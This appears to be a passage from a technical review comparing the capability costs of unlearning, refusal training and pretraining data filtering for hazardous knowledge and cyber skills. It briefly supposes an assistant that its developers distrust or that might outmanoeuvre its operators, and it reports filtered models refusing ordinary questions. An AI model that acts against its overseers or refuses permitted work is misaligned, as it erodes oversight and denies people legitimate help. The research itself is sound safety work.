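REDaCT avoids collapse by leaving the weights unchanged. The model writes a full trace, and a small classifier checks it sentence by sentence for forbidden information. The system cuts the trace at the first leak and inserts a short sequence of learned vectors, called a corrective embedding, where the next words would go. The model continues from there, and the system repeats the check up to three times before checking the answer.

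The corrective embedding is the only thing that training changes on the model's side. It minimises

$$\ell_{\text{refusal}} + \max(0,\, m_1 - \ell_{\text{leak}}) + \max(0,\, \ell_{\text{ordinary}} - m_2),$$

where each $\ell$ is the prediction loss on a possible continuation. The first term makes a refusal more likely. The second makes the leaking text less likely, but stops once its loss reaches the margin $m_1$. The third keeps ordinary reasoning text reasonably likely, and its margin $m_2$ stops that text from crowding out the refusal.

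REDaCT removed every leak from the answers and nearly all from the traces, with no collapse on the original questions. Utility stayed within 0.016 of the original model's. On the largest forget set, one correction was enough for each of the 400 questions and added 5.9 per cent to the response time. When Maccoby and Wang wrote new questions that approached the forgotten facts indirectly, the collapse rate was 7.1 per cent on the smallest set (apparently one question out of about 14) and zero on the others.

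The knowledge remains in the weights, as with other methods that redirect a model while it runs. The model also writes the forbidden reasoning before the system discards it. The method may be acceptable for keeping information from users, but it is less useful to a developer who doesn't trust the assistant itself.

It is also unclear how well the method would work in research. The classifier raised no false alarms on the other invented authors, but telling authors apart is much easier than separating dangerous from useful virology. The corrective embedding steers the model towards ending its reasoning and refusing, so one flagged sentence could end its work on a long problem. The utility score comes from factual questions, so it doesn't measure whether the model can still solve long problems.

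### From mild loss to collapse

How much reasoning survives also depends on how aggressively the developer trains the model to forget. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, and the number of successive removal requests. In one set of experiments, they made Qwen2.5-7B forget a collection of mathematics problems. They intended the model to lose mathematics, so the scores show how damage builds up but provide little evidence about collateral loss.

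| Method | Learning rate | Requests | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 9.0 | 80.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 6.2 | 73.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 1.1 | 30.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 | 21.5 | 74.1 |
| NPO | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 | 24.1 | 71.8 |
| NPO | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| NPO | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

One unlearning request with gradient ascent lowered the GSM8K score by seven points. Doubling the learning rate increased the drop to 50 points, and six requests at the lower rate reduced the score to zero. With NPO, the score held up fairly well after six requests, but not after a hundred, or after six at a higher learning rate. The rise in the MATH score from 9 to 24 per cent is harder to interpret. Unlearning is unlikely to make a model better at mathematics, so the rise may reflect a change in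 how the model presented its answers.

A second set of experiments does measure collateral loss. Xu and colleagues made Yi-6B forget research paper abstracts and GitHub code, then tested it on GSM8K and on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge on which guessing scores 20 per cent.

| Method | Learning rate | Requests | Accuracy on the forget set | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
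| Original | – | – | 78.9 | 73.1 | 39.6 |
| NPO | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 78.3 | 73.3 | 38.7 |
| NPO | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 50.1 | 72.9 | 37.5 |
| NPO | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 | 71.6 | 71.7 | 24.7 |
| NPO | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 37.8 | 62.2 | 1.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 16.8 | 69.5 | 12.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 9.1 | 19.6 | 0.0 |

The best evidence that reasoning can survive unlearning comes from NPO at the middle learning rate, where accuracy fell by 29 points on the forget set but by only two on GSM8K. At six times that rate, the model solved almost no problems.

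CommonsenseQA scores showed little of the damage. After six NPO requests at the highest rate, the CommonsenseQA score had fallen by 1.4 points, while the GSM8K score had fallen by over a third. After gradient ascent at the lowest rate, CommonsenseQA had fallen by 3.6 points and GSM8K by 27.3. The model could still pick an answer from a list when it could no longer work through most problems, which fits the view that long chains of reasoning are fragile.

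A model that scores zero may still have the ability in its weights. When Xu and colleagues retrained the gradient-ascent model from the last row on the forget texts, its GSM8K score returned to 39.9. After a hundred requests at the highest rate, similar retraining left the score at zero. In that second case, the model's average activations had moved more than ten times as far from their original position as in the first. But retraining also brought back the forgotten texts, so it can't be used to repair the model.

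A developer who keeps finding new hazards to remove would likewise be making repeated requests. The evidence comes from models of 6 and 7 billion parameters, but if larger models behave similarly, the first few removals could look safe and a later one could still ruin the model.

### The cost of refusal training

Safety measures other than unlearning can also damage reasoning. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects of training reasoning models to refuse harmful requests, using two sets of 1,000 examples, DirectRefusal and SafeChain. Every DirectRefusal example has the same short thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. The SafeChain examples contain long reasoning about the request before the response. The table shows the results for s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on a general Qwen model with 32 billion parameters.

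| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen model before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| with DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| with SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the model lost about half of its average reasoning score and scored lower than it had before it learned to reason. SafeChain lowered the score by 11 per cent and left half of the harmful answers. It did even less damage to a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which lost one point on GPQA, but harmful answers fell only from 50.7 to 42.1 per cent. Huang and colleagues suggest that the distilled model lost less because SafeChain's examples came from a closely related model.

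By the same measure, plain RMU reduced the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's reasoning score by 26 per cent, and R²MU reduced it by 4 per cent. Because the models differ, we can't use these figures to rank the two kinds of training, but they show that unlearning doesn't necessarily harm reasoning more than the other kind does. Wang and colleagues also used R²MU to make the Qwen model respond more safely to harmful requests, which raised its safety rate from 60 to 86 per cent and lowered its average reasoning score by less than a point.

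Huang and colleagues trained only on safety examples, with nothing to preserve the model's ordinary reasoning, so DirectRefusal is more like R²MU without its reasoning term, which did even more damage. They also used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples, and caution that reinforcement learning might give different results. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to try to improve safety without reducing general ability, rewarding the model for responses that a program can verify. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes another approach, which is to freeze the weights most important for reasoning. Some loss may be hard to avoid, since *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that general performance still fell slightly even with earlier remedies.

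### Problems that need both knowledge and inference

None of these experiments tests models on long scientific problems. AIME and MATH-500 require many steps but little knowledge of the world. GPQA Diamond requires scientific knowledge, but its questions are multiple choice, with four options each. A vaccine researcher might ask an assistant why a new strain escapes existing immunity and how to test the explanation. Answering would require facts from virology and many steps of inference from them.

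An unlearned model could fail to solve a problem because it lacks a fact or because the subject disrupts its reasoning. Researchers could tell which by putting the missing facts in the prompt. If the model then solved the problem, its reasoning had survived, and an assistant with access to a library could make up for much of the lost knowledge. But after RMU, the vocabulary of those facts might disrupt the answer, as it did in Ling and colleagues' test, in which case looking things up would make the assistant worse.

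## Whether leaving knowledge out of training costs less

People who favour data filtering argue that much of the alignment tax comes from removing knowledge from a finished model. A model that never trained on the dangerous material has nothing to remove, so its other abilities should develop much as they would have without the filtering.

The objection is that filters also discard benign text. If a filter drops a whole paper because of one paragraph on making a virus more contagious, the model isn't trained on the paper's account of how antibodies bind to that virus, which a vaccine researcher may need.

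A model trained without a text misses whatever it would have learned from it, but the developer can use the same computing power to train the model on other text. Its knowledge of subjects far from the omitted text should therefore stay about the same or improve slightly. Its knowledge of neighbouring subjects should be weaker than if the text had been kept, provided it would have learned more about them from that text than from the replacement.

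### What a keyword filter discards

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on unfiltered text and others on text with most of the material related to biological weapons removed. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then, in a final stage, on 50 billion tokens with more scientific writing and more question-and-answer examples. The filtered models reached the same total by training on a little of the remaining text more than once.

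To build the filter, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model pick out technical terms from 15,231 papers in Li and colleagues' biology forget set. They kept 6,178 terms. The strong filter discarded every document that contained at least two of these terms. This removed 8.4 per cent of the web documents (about 35 million out of 410 million) and 9.4 per cent of the documents in the final stage. The weak filter did the same to the web documents, but in the final stage it used a small classifier to review the flagged documents and discarded 5 per cent of all documents in that stage.

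A random sample of the terms includes "inactivated vaccine", "memory B cells" and "bioinformatics". A web page on how an inactivated vaccine produces memory B cells contains two of them, so the strong filter would discard it.

The keyword list caught 98 per cent of the hazardous documents in labelled test sets, but 42 to 56 per cent of the documents it flagged were benign. Hazardous documents made up more than a third of these test sets and are far rarer on the web, so the benign share of what the filter actually discarded was probably higher. O'Brien and colleagues also built a much milder filter, which discarded a flagged document only if the classifier gave some part of it a better than even chance of being hazardous. This filter discarded 0.94 per cent of the web documents, about a ninth as many as the strong filter.

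They over-filtered on purpose to let through as little hazardous text as possible, and they expect better classifiers to remove less harmless text. They also warn that removing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard benchmarks don't show.

### General ability after filtering

O'Brien and colleagues measured general ability with MMLU and three other tests. PIQA tests common sense about physical objects, LAMBADA tests prediction of the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag tests choosing the plausible continuation of an everyday scene. They measured hazardous knowledge with two versions of the WMDP biology questions, one that shows the model the four options and one that doesn't. In the second version, the model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability. This makes it harder for the model to pick the right answer by comparing the options. All scores are percentages.

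| Filter | Hazardous biology, options listed | Hazardous biology, options hidden | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 76.4 | 47.1 | 55.8 |
| Keywords only (strong) | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 75.7 | 47.3 | 55.9 |
| Classifier review in the final stage (weak) | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 76.9 | 54.1 | 55.8 |
| Classifier review of the web text | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 77.2 | 48.9 | 55.7 |
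| Classifier review in both stages | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 78.4 | 51.8 | 55.4 |

The average score on the four general tests fell by half a point with the strong filter and rose by 1.8 points with the weak one. The rise comes almost entirely from LAMBADA and may not be real. The unfiltered model scored 51.9 on LAMBADA in another comparison in the same paper, and measured against that score, the gain on LAMBADA is two points instead of seven. Without LAMBADA, all four filtered models are within 0.8 of a point of the unfiltered one.

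Filtering looks slightly worse on MMLU. The strong filter lowered the score by 1.7 points, and the unfiltered model was only 20 points above guessing, so filtering removed about 9 per cent of that margin. By the same measure, Li and colleagues' three models lost between 2.5 and 4.2 per cent under RMU. We can't conclude that filtering does more damage than RMU, because the models differ and each row of the table is a single training run. Part of the drop is also intended, since MMLU includes virology. But the figures don't support the idea that a crude filter has no side effects.

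The two models with a keyword-only filter in the final training stage lost about 1.7 points on MMLU, while the two with a classifier review in that stage lost 0.1 and 1.0. Almost a third of that stage's data was academic text, so discarding benign documents may do the most harm there.

The filters also removed less knowledge than the best unlearning methods did, at least when the test listed the answer options. In that format, the filtered models lost between a third and a half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. The filtered models may know less than these scores suggest, because a model can do well on WMDP without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the full set of biology questions. For their own test, they left out 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone,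 but some clues may remain. With the options hidden, all the filtered models scored close to guessing.

### A tie with circuit breaking

O'Brien and colleagues also applied an unlearning method, circuit breaking, to their unfiltered model, which allows a much fairer comparison. Circuit breaking resembles RMU, but it turns the activations for forget texts in a direction unrelated to their original one instead of moving them to a random point.

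Filtering and circuit breaking had "similarly minor effects on general capabilities". Circuit breaking removed slightly more hazardous knowledge when the answer options were listed, and filtering removed slightly more when they were hidden. This is the most direct evidence on whether filtering does less harm to general capabilities, and it shows no clear advantage for either approach. The comparison is direct because both approaches shared an architecture, an unfiltered baseline and a set of tests.

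The tie covers only broad tests, on which unlearned models had already looked nearly undamaged. O'Brien and colleagues report no apparent net loss of "non-bio capabilities", a finding that does not cover benign biology. They treat high-school and college biology as knowledge worth keeping, but exclude virology and medical genetics from that group because these subjects overlap so much with the hazardous questions. A vaccine researcher can therefore learn little about her own field from the general results, and if the model lost knowledge of it, much of that loss would count as intended.

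### Filtering words instead of documents

A finer filter could in principle keep the benign parts of a document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compares dropping whole documents with dropping individual tokens. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. Models of this size are too weak to show dangerous skills, so they removed medicine instead and tried to keep biology. They counted virology, immunology and disease as medicine, and non-medical genetics and biochemistry as biology.

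One document classifier labelled 18 per cent of documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Of all documents, 77 per cent contained at least one medical token. A document filter therefore discards a lot of non-medical text and still leaves some medical text behind.

For token filtering, a small classifier uses the words on both sides of each token to decide whether it is medical, because a word such as "virus" can refer to biology or to computer security. Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering the medical tokens, neither of which trains the model to predict them. Masking leaves the tokens in the text as context, while removal replaces them with a blank marker.

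The researchers varied the classifiers' strictness so that the filters dropped between 3 and 50 per cent of all tokens, and trained a 521-million-parameter model at each setting. Among models that were equally bad at predicting medical papers, those trained with token filtering were better at predicting biology papers. Some of the loss in neighbouring subjects therefore comes from imprecise filtering, and developers can avoid that part.

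The difference between the two kinds of filtering grew with scale. Rathi and Radford estimated how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as a filtered one. For the largest model, the estimate was about one seven-thousandth of the power they had used when the filter removed tokens, and about one thirtieth when it removed whole documents. Larger models fell further behind their unfiltered counterparts in medicine. These estimates measure how much the filter removed, but they don't show that the side effects on biology shrank as models grew.

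To measure the side effects of filtering, the 1.8-billion-parameter models were trained to answer multiple-choice questions. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to guessing. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no effect on other sciences or on subjects outside science. Document filtering preserved the subjects meant to be kept about equally well, but it left more medical knowledge on two of the three medical tests.

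As Rathi and Radford made the filter stricter and dropped more tokens, the models got worse at predicting every kind of text. They argue that a very strict filter can still work for a large model, because the model can learn the benign subjects from whatever text remains. That would help a developer who has only a poor classifier, but the model would still be somewhat worse than one trained with a precise filter.

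### Two side effects that exam scores miss

The filtered models also failed differently from unlearned ones. When Rathi and Radford asked how adults get botulism, a form of food poisoning, the model with masked tokens gave a fluent answer that listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. They meant to remove medical knowledge, so this isn't collateral loss. But a researcher who asks about a missing subject would notice RMU's strings of unconnected words at once, while she might believe a fluent falsehood if it were less absurd than this one.

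The other side effect appeared when the researchers trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The model with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, but did not refuse ordinary questions notably more often. An assistant that refuses harmless requests is less useful even if its knowledge is intact, and a multiple-choice test that scores only the four options would not detect these refusals.

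Rathi and Radford suggest that the models learn to refuse by telling familiar text from unfamiliar text. If so, the filter's precision matters for behaviour as well as knowledge, because a model may misjudge what to refuse if the filter also removed a lot of ordinary writing from its training data.

### What happens to subjects next to biology

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of filtering on near and distant subjects separately. They trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7 per cent of the tokens. A weak filter removed only those articles. A strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, which often contain some biology. All the models trained for the same number of steps.

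On culture, geography, history and society, both filtered models predicted text slightly better than the unfiltered model, because more of their training was on these subjects. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, the model with the weak filter did worse than the unfiltered one, even though it had trained on all the Wikipedia articles about those subjects that the classifier had labelled correctly, and had trained on them slightly more than the unfiltered model had. Training on biology articles probably also improves a model's predictions about medicine.

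Given this result, better filters could prevent only some of the damage. A perfect classifier would stop a developer from discarding medical articles by mistake, but the model would still lose what it would have learned about medicine from biology. The strict filter did more damage to the neighbouring subjects because it also removed articles about them.

Shilov and colleagues proposed an alternative called selective gradient masking, which keeps all the text but confines what the model learns from biology to a small part of the network. In each layer, they set aside one of the 32 attention heads (components that combine information from different tokens) and 64 of the 4,096 other internal units. When the model trains on a biology article, only the weights in this reserved part change. For some of the other articles, training switches the reserved part off, so the model learns to work without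 it. After training, the developer sets the reserved part's weights to zero.

On subjects far from biology, the final model was slightly worse than the unfiltered one, a loss that Shilov and colleagues equate to losing 5 or 6 per cent of the training compute. On subjects close to biology, it did worse than the model with the weak filter but better than the one with the strict filter. They accept the lower performance because the method removed more knowledge of biology than either filter and is less affected by articles the classifier mislabelled.

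An alignment tax of 5 or 6 per cent is tiny compared with the tenfold cost that Leike thinks automated alignment research could tolerate. But the figure covers only subjects that aren't closely related to the omitted knowledge. A developer can't necessarily restore performance in a closely related subject by training longer on text that lacks the relevant biology.

Shilov and colleagues measured only prediction loss, because their models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous knowledge. They also think biology makes up a larger share of Wikipedia than hazardous material does of real training data. A precise filter for real hazards might therefore do less damage than theirs did. But the keyword filter in *Deep Ignorance* discarded more than 8 per cent of documents, so a developer with an imprecise filter does not get this benefit.

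### Proteins have cleaner labels than prose

The smallest measured side effects come from models trained on proteins rather than human language. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, and a protein language model learns to fill in hidden letters. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in their training data.

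On non-viral proteins, the filter raised or lowered prediction loss by at most 0.008 nats at any size. A nat is the unit of loss measured with natural logarithms, so 0.008 nats corresponds to a change in perplexity of about 0.8 per cent. The test used 3,000 sequences, enough for Maiwald and colleagues to rule out a change larger than 0.02 nats.

They also tested whether the models could predict the effects of mutations, by having them rank mutated versions of a protein according to how well each works. The score is the rank correlation between the model's ranking and laboratory measurements, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. At 3 billion parameters, removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the average score across 31 sets of viral measurements by 0.124, while non-viral predictions hardly changed. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters,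 the filtered ones improved 99 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones on non-viral proteins but only 36 per cent as much on viral ones.

The filter even seemed to help slightly on another non-viral task, predicting which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. The largest model's score rose by 0.6 percentage points. Maiwald and colleagues also point to an earlier protein model, ESM3-open, whose developers left many viral proteins out of its training data with little harm to its non-viral predictions.

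Labelling is much easier for proteins than for prose. Each protein has its own database entry that records which organism it comes from, so the developer doesn't need a classifier to predict what the entry is about. Entries also don't mix subjects the way web pages can. Maiwald and colleagues could also find related proteins by comparing sequences, and one of their filters removed non-viral proteins that closely resembled viral ones. A sentence about cell culture, however, might come from a weapons manual or a vaccine trial, and no database records its source.

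Viral and non-viral proteins also seem easier to separate than biology and medicine. The tiny change in loss suggests that a model learns little about non-viral proteins from viral ones, whereas the model apparently learned something about medicine from the Wikipedia articles on biology.

Even with clean labels, developers still have to decide what is hazardous, because the labels record only where a protein comes from. The drop of 0.124 counts as a success in the experiment, but a vaccine researcher might want the same model to predict which mutations will help a virus evade immunity. The drop was also very uneven, at 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. A developer worried mainly about influenza would have given up predictions about HIV and gained almost no protection.

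### Cheaper removal or coarser tests

Filtering probably does less harm to distant subjects than many kinds of unlearning do. When Shilov and colleagues filtered out biology, prediction loss on distant subjects fell slightly. In *PreUnlearn*, unlearning raised it, though only a little with the milder methods. The comparison isn't exact, because the models and the removed subjects differ, but the result makes sense. A filter takes nothing away from a distant subject and frees up training time for it, while unlearning changes weights that the subject already uses.

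The evidence is weaker for neighbouring subjects. Rathi and Radford found a slight loss in biology, and Shilov and colleagues found one in the subjects around it, so filtering, like unlearning, generally does more damage to subjects closer to the removed material. O'Brien and colleagues' tests are too broad to show whether filtering does less of this damage than unlearning. To find out, researchers could use Ko and colleagues' adjacent questions or Rinberg and colleagues' ranked topics to compare a filtered model with an unlearned one of the same architecture. O'Brien and colleagues have released both kinds of model.

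Another of their experiments suggests that filtering has an advantage close to the removed subject. They had a language model write 1,000 questions about hazardous biology from the abstracts of research papers, then tested their models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered and unfiltered models did well, but models with circuit breaking often failed even though the prompt contained the answer.

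O'Brien and colleagues treat this as a weakness of filtering, since an attacker could supply the missing information, but it would help a vaccine researcher. Filtering, unlike RMU, doesn't scramble a model's response to the vocabulary of virology, so a filtered model could make up for some of its missing knowledge by looking things up. Filtering is less attractive to a developer who fears misuse by the assistant itself, because an assistant with access to a library could look up the dangerous material too.

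Filtering also takes little computing power but is slow to revise. The most thorough filter in *Deep Ignorance* added 0.83 per cent to the computing power used for training. But if a developer discovers a new hazard after training, leaving it out requires another training run. One run took O'Brien and colleagues about five days on 128 high-end processors, and a frontier model takes far more. Rathi and Radford also found that filtering was roughly ten times less effective when it began 40 per cent of the way through training. A developer who measures the alignment tax in months of delay might therefore still prefer unlearning, even if it damages the model more.

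How well a filtered model resists later retraining is a separate question from how much ability it loses elsewhere.

Applying these results to a frontier research assistant requires extrapolation. The largest language models in these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters and scored about 45 per cent on MMLU, and O'Brien and colleagues did not train them to hold conversations. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about long scientific reasoning. It's also hard to predict whether filtering would harm more capable models more or less. A more capable model may need fewer texts to learn a subject close to the filtered one, so it could lose less when the filter discards some of those texts. But it may also be better at applying what it learns in one field to another, in which case it would lose more from each missing field.

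## Whether findings about facts hold for cyber, persuasion and strategy skills

Most unlearning experiments removed facts, such as details about an invented author or a virus. A developer who wants a research assistant that can't break into computers, manipulate people or outmanoeuvre its operators has to remove competences. One argument holds that this would do more damage:

1. Unlearning does little damage when the developer can list what the model should lose.
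2. A developer can't list a competence in this way, because it draws on general abilities that harmless work also needs.
3. Removing a competence therefore harms other work more than removing facts does.

Defenders of removal can reply that developers need to remove only the final, specialised part of a skill. Breaking into computers, for example, requires reading code, understanding networks and turning a flaw into a working attack. A model that lost only the third ability could still program.

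### Listing what the model should lose

The first premise holds up well for short lists of facts, such as those that JensUn++ and CIR removed with few side effects. Unlearning doesn't strictly require a list, since RMU used research papers and code, but a more exact list might have kept RMU from also removing introductory virology from two models.

To unlearn a skill, the developer has to collect examples of it in use. *Dissecting Language Models* (2024) describes removing abilities by pruning parts of the network, and warns that this works only when a dataset neatly captures the ability. Programming nearly meets that condition, because collections of coding problems exist and a computer can check the answers.

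*Reveal and Release* (2025) describes an attempt to remove a model's ability to program. Ready-made examples of what to forget were scarce, so the researchers gave the model exercises from MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and used its solutions as the forget set. Afterwards, the model solved none of the problems on the first attempt in MBPP+, a version with 35 times as many test cases. They report that it could still solve GSM8K arithmetic problems, even though earlier work had found that coding and mathematics activate overlapping neurons. But the retain set consisted of GSM8K training questions, so this test covered the one other skill that the training had protected.

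*Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) reports similar selectivity without training. Questions that call for the same skill produce activations that lie close together, so a simple boundary can separate them from other questions. The model abstains whenever a question's activations fall inside that boundary. The tests covered mathematics, Python and comprehension in seven languages. In most cases, performance fell by more than 80 per cent on the unwanted skill and by less than 10 per cent on other skills and MMLU. However, the ability remains in the weights. The method also has to recognise which questions call for the skill, and a request to find a bug in a program can look the same whether the user wants to repair the program or attack it.

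These results suggest that a developer can remove programming from a model and keep arithmetic. But a research assistant needs programming, so its developer would have to remove hacking and keep programming, and those two skills have much more in common than programming and arithmetic do. *Dissecting Language Models* also leaves open whether pruning removes knowledge of programming principles or only the ability to handle prompts in the usual format of coding questions.

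### Whether skills grow out of general ability

Barez and colleagues support the second premise by distinguishing knowledge from capabilities. They think a piece of knowledge tends to occupy a limited part of a model, while a capability arises when many pieces of knowledge, often from different fields, interact, and so involves far more of the parameters.

The AI company Anthropic has published evidence from much larger models. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, this general-purpose model had no training aimed at cyber tasks but still outperformed its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on them. Anthropic thinks the skill probably came from general improvement and gives the same explanation for Sonnet 5.

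This supports the premise but doesn't establish that the skill is inseparable from the models' other abilities. Anthropic's training data includes plenty of public internet text about security, so the models didn't have to derive hacking from general ability alone. Even a skill that grows out of general ability can depend on a few components that harmless work doesn't use.

Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by removing facts instead of skills. For a model that might act against its developers, Barez and colleagues suggest removing what it knows about its own situation, such as who made it and how they train it. But an assistant that helps with AI research would need much of this knowledge.

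### Removing a mathematical skill

The closest experiment to removing a trained skill is in mathematics. In *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on GSM8K problems. The model first learned to imitate solutions, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. They then tried to remove its skill at counting and probability, geometry, and number theory, three categories of MATH problem. They measured side effects on the other MATH categories, such as algebra, and on new GSM8K problems. The table shows the number of correct answers.

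| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Target categories (of 150) | Other MATH (of 200) | GSM8K (of 256) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 34 | 58 | 124 |
| After imitation | 43 | 79 | 191 |
| After reinforcement learning | 45 | 77 | 188 |
| Gradient ascent on all weights | 22 | 56 | 172 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 44 | 74 | 187 |
| MAST | 37 | 76 | 190 |
| MAST, stronger setting | 28 | 71 | 182 |

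Gradient ascent on all weights lowered accuracy by 15.3 percentage points on the target categories, 10.5 on other MATH problems and 6.25 on GSM8K. The model lost about 0.7 points on the other MATH problems for each point lost on the target, and ended up slightly worse on them than before the training. Despite this damage, accuracy on a sample of 1,000 MMLU questions fell only from 38.1 to 37.6 per cent.

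Zhou and colleagues found almost no room to adjust the method. When they reduced the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶, the model lost only three correct answers on the target skill. When they raised it to 7 × 10⁻⁶, the GSM8K score fell to 13 out of 256. Adding a retain term protected the other skills but also the target skill, where correct answers fell only from 45 to 44.

Their own method, MAST, changes only some of the weights. It scores each attention tensor, a block of weights that helps the model combine information from different tokens, by

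$$s_t = \rho_t \cdot \log\left(1 + \lVert \Delta_t \rVert_F^2\right) \cdot \left(1 + |c_t|\right).$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is the change that reinforcement learning made to block $t$, and $\rho_t$ is the share of that change outside the main directions of the original weights. The cosine $c_t$ measures how closely the change lines up with the gradient of the forget loss. A block therefore scores highly if reinforcement learning changed it a lot and the forget loss acts along the same line. MAST runs gradient ascent on the 96 highest-scoring blocks out of 112 and freezes the rest of the network.

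This reduced the target score from 45 to 37, while the model lost one correct answer on the other MATH problems and gained two on GSM8K. The drop on the target is small but unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0078), and three runs gave scores of 37, 37 and 41. On the other MATH problems, the data are compatible with anything from a four-point gain to a five-point loss. A stronger setting lowered the target score to 28, and also lowered scores by 3.0 points on the other categories and 2.3 on GSM8K. At this setting, the model lost about 0.26 points on the other categories for each point lost on the target, well under half the rate of ordinary gradient ascent.

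These figures favour the reply that unlearning only has to remove the last layer of skill. Training had raised the target score by 11 correct answers. The milder setting reversed eight of them with almost no side effects, and the stronger one pushed the score below its starting level with somewhat more side effects. But the amount removed only loosely matches what training added. MAST chose its weights based on the changes made during reinforcement learning, yet it removed more than the two correct answers that stage had added.

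MAST was much less selective on a second model, Qwen3-1.7B. It lowered accuracy by 6 points on the target and by 8.5 points on the other MATH problems, which it should have left intact. Accuracy on GSM8K rose by two points. Ordinary gradient ascent did worse, lowering accuracy by 5.3 points on the target, 14 on the other MATH problems and 10.9 on GSM8K.

The ranking of the blocks may also matter less than freezing the rest of the network. When Zhou and colleagues chose 96 attention blocks at random, the first Qwen model forgot roughly as much as it did under MAST and scored 182 to 186 on GSM8K, compared with 190 under MAST.

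Their experiment also shows why skills and facts need different tests. Both unlearning methods made the model less likely to write out the worked solution but more likely to give the correct final answer when tested on the answer alone. A researcher who checked only the probability of the correct answer would conclude that the model had forgotten nothing.

Extending these results to a frontier assistant is an inference, partly because both models have fewer than 2 billion parameters. MAST also relies on comparing the model with a copy from before the reinforcement learning. If the model gained cyber skill gradually along with its other skills, the developer has no earlier copy that lacks cyber skill but is otherwise just as capable.

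### Cyber skill, programming and defence

Much of the work of breaking into a program is debugging. The attacker traces how input moves through the code, looks for a place where the program does something its author didn't intend, and works out which input would trigger it. A programmer who wants to fix the fault does the same. The attacker must then write an exploit, which uses the fault to do something harmful, such as taking control of the machine. This last step is the best candidate for a specialised layer of skill that a developer could remove from a model.

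Anthropic's own tests suggest that a model can be good at finding software vulnerabilities without being equally good at exploiting them. Quartz (2026) reports that in a test based on OSS-Fuzz, a project that checks open-source software for faults, Opus 5 found vulnerabilities 79.4 per cent of the time and Anthropic's more capable Mythos 5 found them 80 per cent of the time. But Mythos 5 produced working exploits in 13 challenges and Opus 5 in only 4. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic says this gap is deliberate, because it avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks.

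The comparison can't show how much of the gap came from that decision, because the two models differ in other ways. Writing exploits may simply be harder, so a less capable model would fall behind there first. Leaving out training is also closer to data filtering than to unlearning, because Anthropic had nothing to remove afterwards.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it disclosed that it had also "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training, but gave no figure for the effect. The model was better than Opus 4.6 at software engineering, and The Decoder reports that its score on a test of reasoning about documents rose from 57.1 to 80.6 per cent. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, says its cyber ability is similar to Opus 4.6's. So a frontier model can get much better at work that matters to a researcher while its cyber skill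 changes little. To measure the side effects of these efforts, Anthropic would have to compare the model with a version trained without them.

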